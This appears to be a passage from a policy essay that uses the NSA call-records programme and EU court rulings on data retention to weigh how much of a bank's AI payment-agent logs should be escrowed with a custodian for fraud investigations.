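1. The government applies to the FISA court with a "specific selection term", such as a phone number. It must show reasonable grounds to believe that the call records are relevant to the investigation, and a reasonable suspicion that the term is linked to international terrorism.
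2. If a judge agrees, the order can last up to 180 days, and the government can apply to extend it.
3. The phone companies search their own records and send the NSA the calls of the first number, every day if the order says so.
4. The NSA can then use the numbers in those results to obtain a second set of records, but it can't go any further.
5. The government must promptly destroy records that it finds are not foreign intelligence.

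In an emergency, the attorney general could demand records before applying to the court, but had to apply within seven days. The Act did not require companies to keep records for longer than they otherwise would. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan collection of court cases, the new rules took effect on 29 November 2015 and the FISA court granted an order under them the next day.

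The procedure still gave the NSA many records. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the NSA received about 151 million in 2016 from orders with 42 targets, 534 million in 2017 from orders with 40, and 434 million in 2018 from orders with 11. These totals include duplicates, since two companies may each record the same call. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that the records from late May to December 2018 involved 19,372,544 different phone numbers. Some of those records may have come from orders issued in 2017, so dividing that figure by 11 could overstate how many phone numbers each new target added. Even so, a judge's approval of one phone number gave the NSA access to the records of many people the court had never considered.

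An investigation of the bank's fraud could spread in the same way. The investigator might start with the fraudster's account, then ask for the logs of every customer whose money went there, and then for those customers' other payments. An escrow contract should therefore limit how many of these steps one request may cover, and require a new request to the key holders for any further steps.

### Wrong records and poor value

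In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had begun deleting all the call records it had received under the Act since 2015. Its analysts had noticed technical irregularities in data from the phone companies, and the NSA had no authority to receive some of the records. It could not separate those from the lawful ones, so it deleted everything.

In a separate statement in PCLOB's 2020 report on the programme, board members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc said the errors had recurred despite considerable efforts to prevent them. The errors were hard to prevent partly because the companies had created the records for business purposes, not intelligence work. The NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the programme's legal authority expired in March 2020.

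Felten and LeBlanc put the programme's cost at more than $100 million over three years. The board counted 15 intelligence reports from the programme, of which only two gave the FBI new information. One led the FBI to look into a person and take no further action, and the other led to a new investigation. The board found that the Act had authorised the programme and found no deliberate abuse, so the programme's main failings were in reliability and usefulness.

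Nobody tried a private custodian, so this is little evidence of how well one would have done. A custodian might have found the errors earlier if it had checked each company's records on arrival, as domain-name custodians do. But it would have depended on the same billing systems, and one faulty update of its own could have corrupted every company's records at once.

In the bank's escrow, the keys would limit the damage from some of these errors. If the custodian sent an investigator logs from the wrong days, the investigator could not open them. The keys would not help if the bank's software had put the wrong data into a log, such as employees' private messages. The contract should specify how an investigator must report such material and who then deletes it.

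### The European objection to storage

The American advisers objected mainly to storage by the government and were willing to let private companies keep the records. Private companies in the European Union were already keeping such records. A 2006 directive required member states to make phone and internet companies store data on everyone's communications for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use it against serious crime. The data included numbers, times and locations, but not content.

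The EU Court of Justice struck the directive down in April 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and by applicants in Austria. The court held that storing the data intruded on privacy even if no one later read it, and that access by the authorities was a further intrusion. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive failed the proportionality test, which allows a law to interfere with a fundamental right only as far as is strictly necessary. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime. It also lacked proper limits on access, did not require a court or independent body to approve requests, and did not guarantee that companies would destroy the data when the retention period ended.

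After the judgment, governments could still argue that better access rules would make general retention lawful, but the court rejected this argument in later cases. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that EU law did not allow general retention of this data for fighting crime. In a 2022 case brought by Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish jury had convicted of murder partly on phone records, it said that strict access rules could not make up for the intrusion that general retention causes. The Irish government had argued that solving serious crimes required general retention. The court answered that investigators had other methods and that effective prosecution did not depend on any single one.

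The court also rejected general retention for short periods. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it ruled against a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. The bank's two-year deposit would last about ten times as long as the longer of those periods.

The court has allowed several narrower kinds of retention, mostly in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020).

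| What the court allows | Conditions | A similar approach to agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted retention | Objective criteria, such as groups of people linked to serious crime or places with a lot of it | Deposit only the logs of certain agents or certain kinds of action |
| A "quick freeze" of existing data | An order to preserve data that companies still have, for serious crime or national security | Preserve logs after an alert or complaint |
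| General retention of internet addresses | Limited storage time; since 2024, also for less serious offences if companies store the addresses separately from other data | Keep only a list of which agent acted for whom |
| General retention of all traffic data | A serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable, a time limit, and review by a court or independent body | Probably none for an ordinary bank |

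The 2024 judgment on internet addresses is the most encouraging for escrow. The court accepted general storage of the addresses for investigating online copyright infringement, provided that companies kept them strictly apart from other data so that nobody could draw detailed conclusions about a person's private life. How a custodian stores data can therefore affect how serious the intrusion is. But an internet address reveals little on its own, and the court has not said that encryption would make it acceptable to store everything.

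### Depositing fewer logs

These judgments concern laws that force companies to keep data for the authorities, so they don't directly govern a contract between the bank and its custodian. But the bank still needs a legal ground under the GDPR to store personal data, even in encrypted form. It can't ask every clerk named on an invoice for consent, so it would probably have to show that it has a legitimate interest in keeping the log, that the storage is necessary, and that the clerk's interests don't outweigh its own. Strict release rules would help with the last point but wouldn't show that the bank needed to store the log.

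A law requiring every operator to escrow full logs would be easier to challenge under the court's reasoning. The EU AI Act's six-month retention minimum is narrower because it covers only high-risk systems and doesn't require the full content of each exchange. No court has yet tested it against these judgments.

The bank could copy the court's targeted approach by depositing full entries only when its agent pays a new account or sends more than a set sum, and fingerprints of everything else. The fraudulent payment went to a new account, so the custodian would have the invoice and the agent's reasoning. But if the fraudster had first sent the account details in an email in April, the custodian would have only a fingerprint of that email. The bank's software would also have to apply the test correctly. If it mistook the fraudster's account for the supplier's usual one, it would deposit only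 a fingerprint of the most important entry.

A quick freeze would store even less, since the bank would seal a log only after an alert or a complaint. It would have failed in the worked example, because the bank had deleted its readable copy before the supplier complained in July. Storing less protects people who will never be involved in an investigation, but it harms those who discover their losses late. A compromise would be to deposit everything, keep all of it for perhaps six months, and keep only the high-risk entries for the full two years. That would have been enough for the July complaint.

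### How agent logs differ from phone records

Agent logs reveal more than phone records because they include content. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court said the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it did not let anyone learn what people had said. A law that made companies keep full agent logs, including emails and documents, could face a more basic objection than the one that defeated the directive.

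But the bank's log is mainly a record of what the bank's own software did. It isn't a years-long record of a citizen's calls, and the customer already expects the bank to keep some record of each payment. An investigator would usually be looking for the bank's mistakes, while the NSA was looking for suspects among the people in the records. These are good reasons to allow more storage of a payment agent's logs than of everyone's call records.

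They apply much less to a personal assistant that reads its owner's email, books medical appointments and drafts messages to family. A company may run the software, but a log of everything it did in two years would reveal far more about the owner's life than a phone bill. The operator might deposit only records of purchases and other actions with legal effects, and let the owner decide whether anyone should keep the rest.
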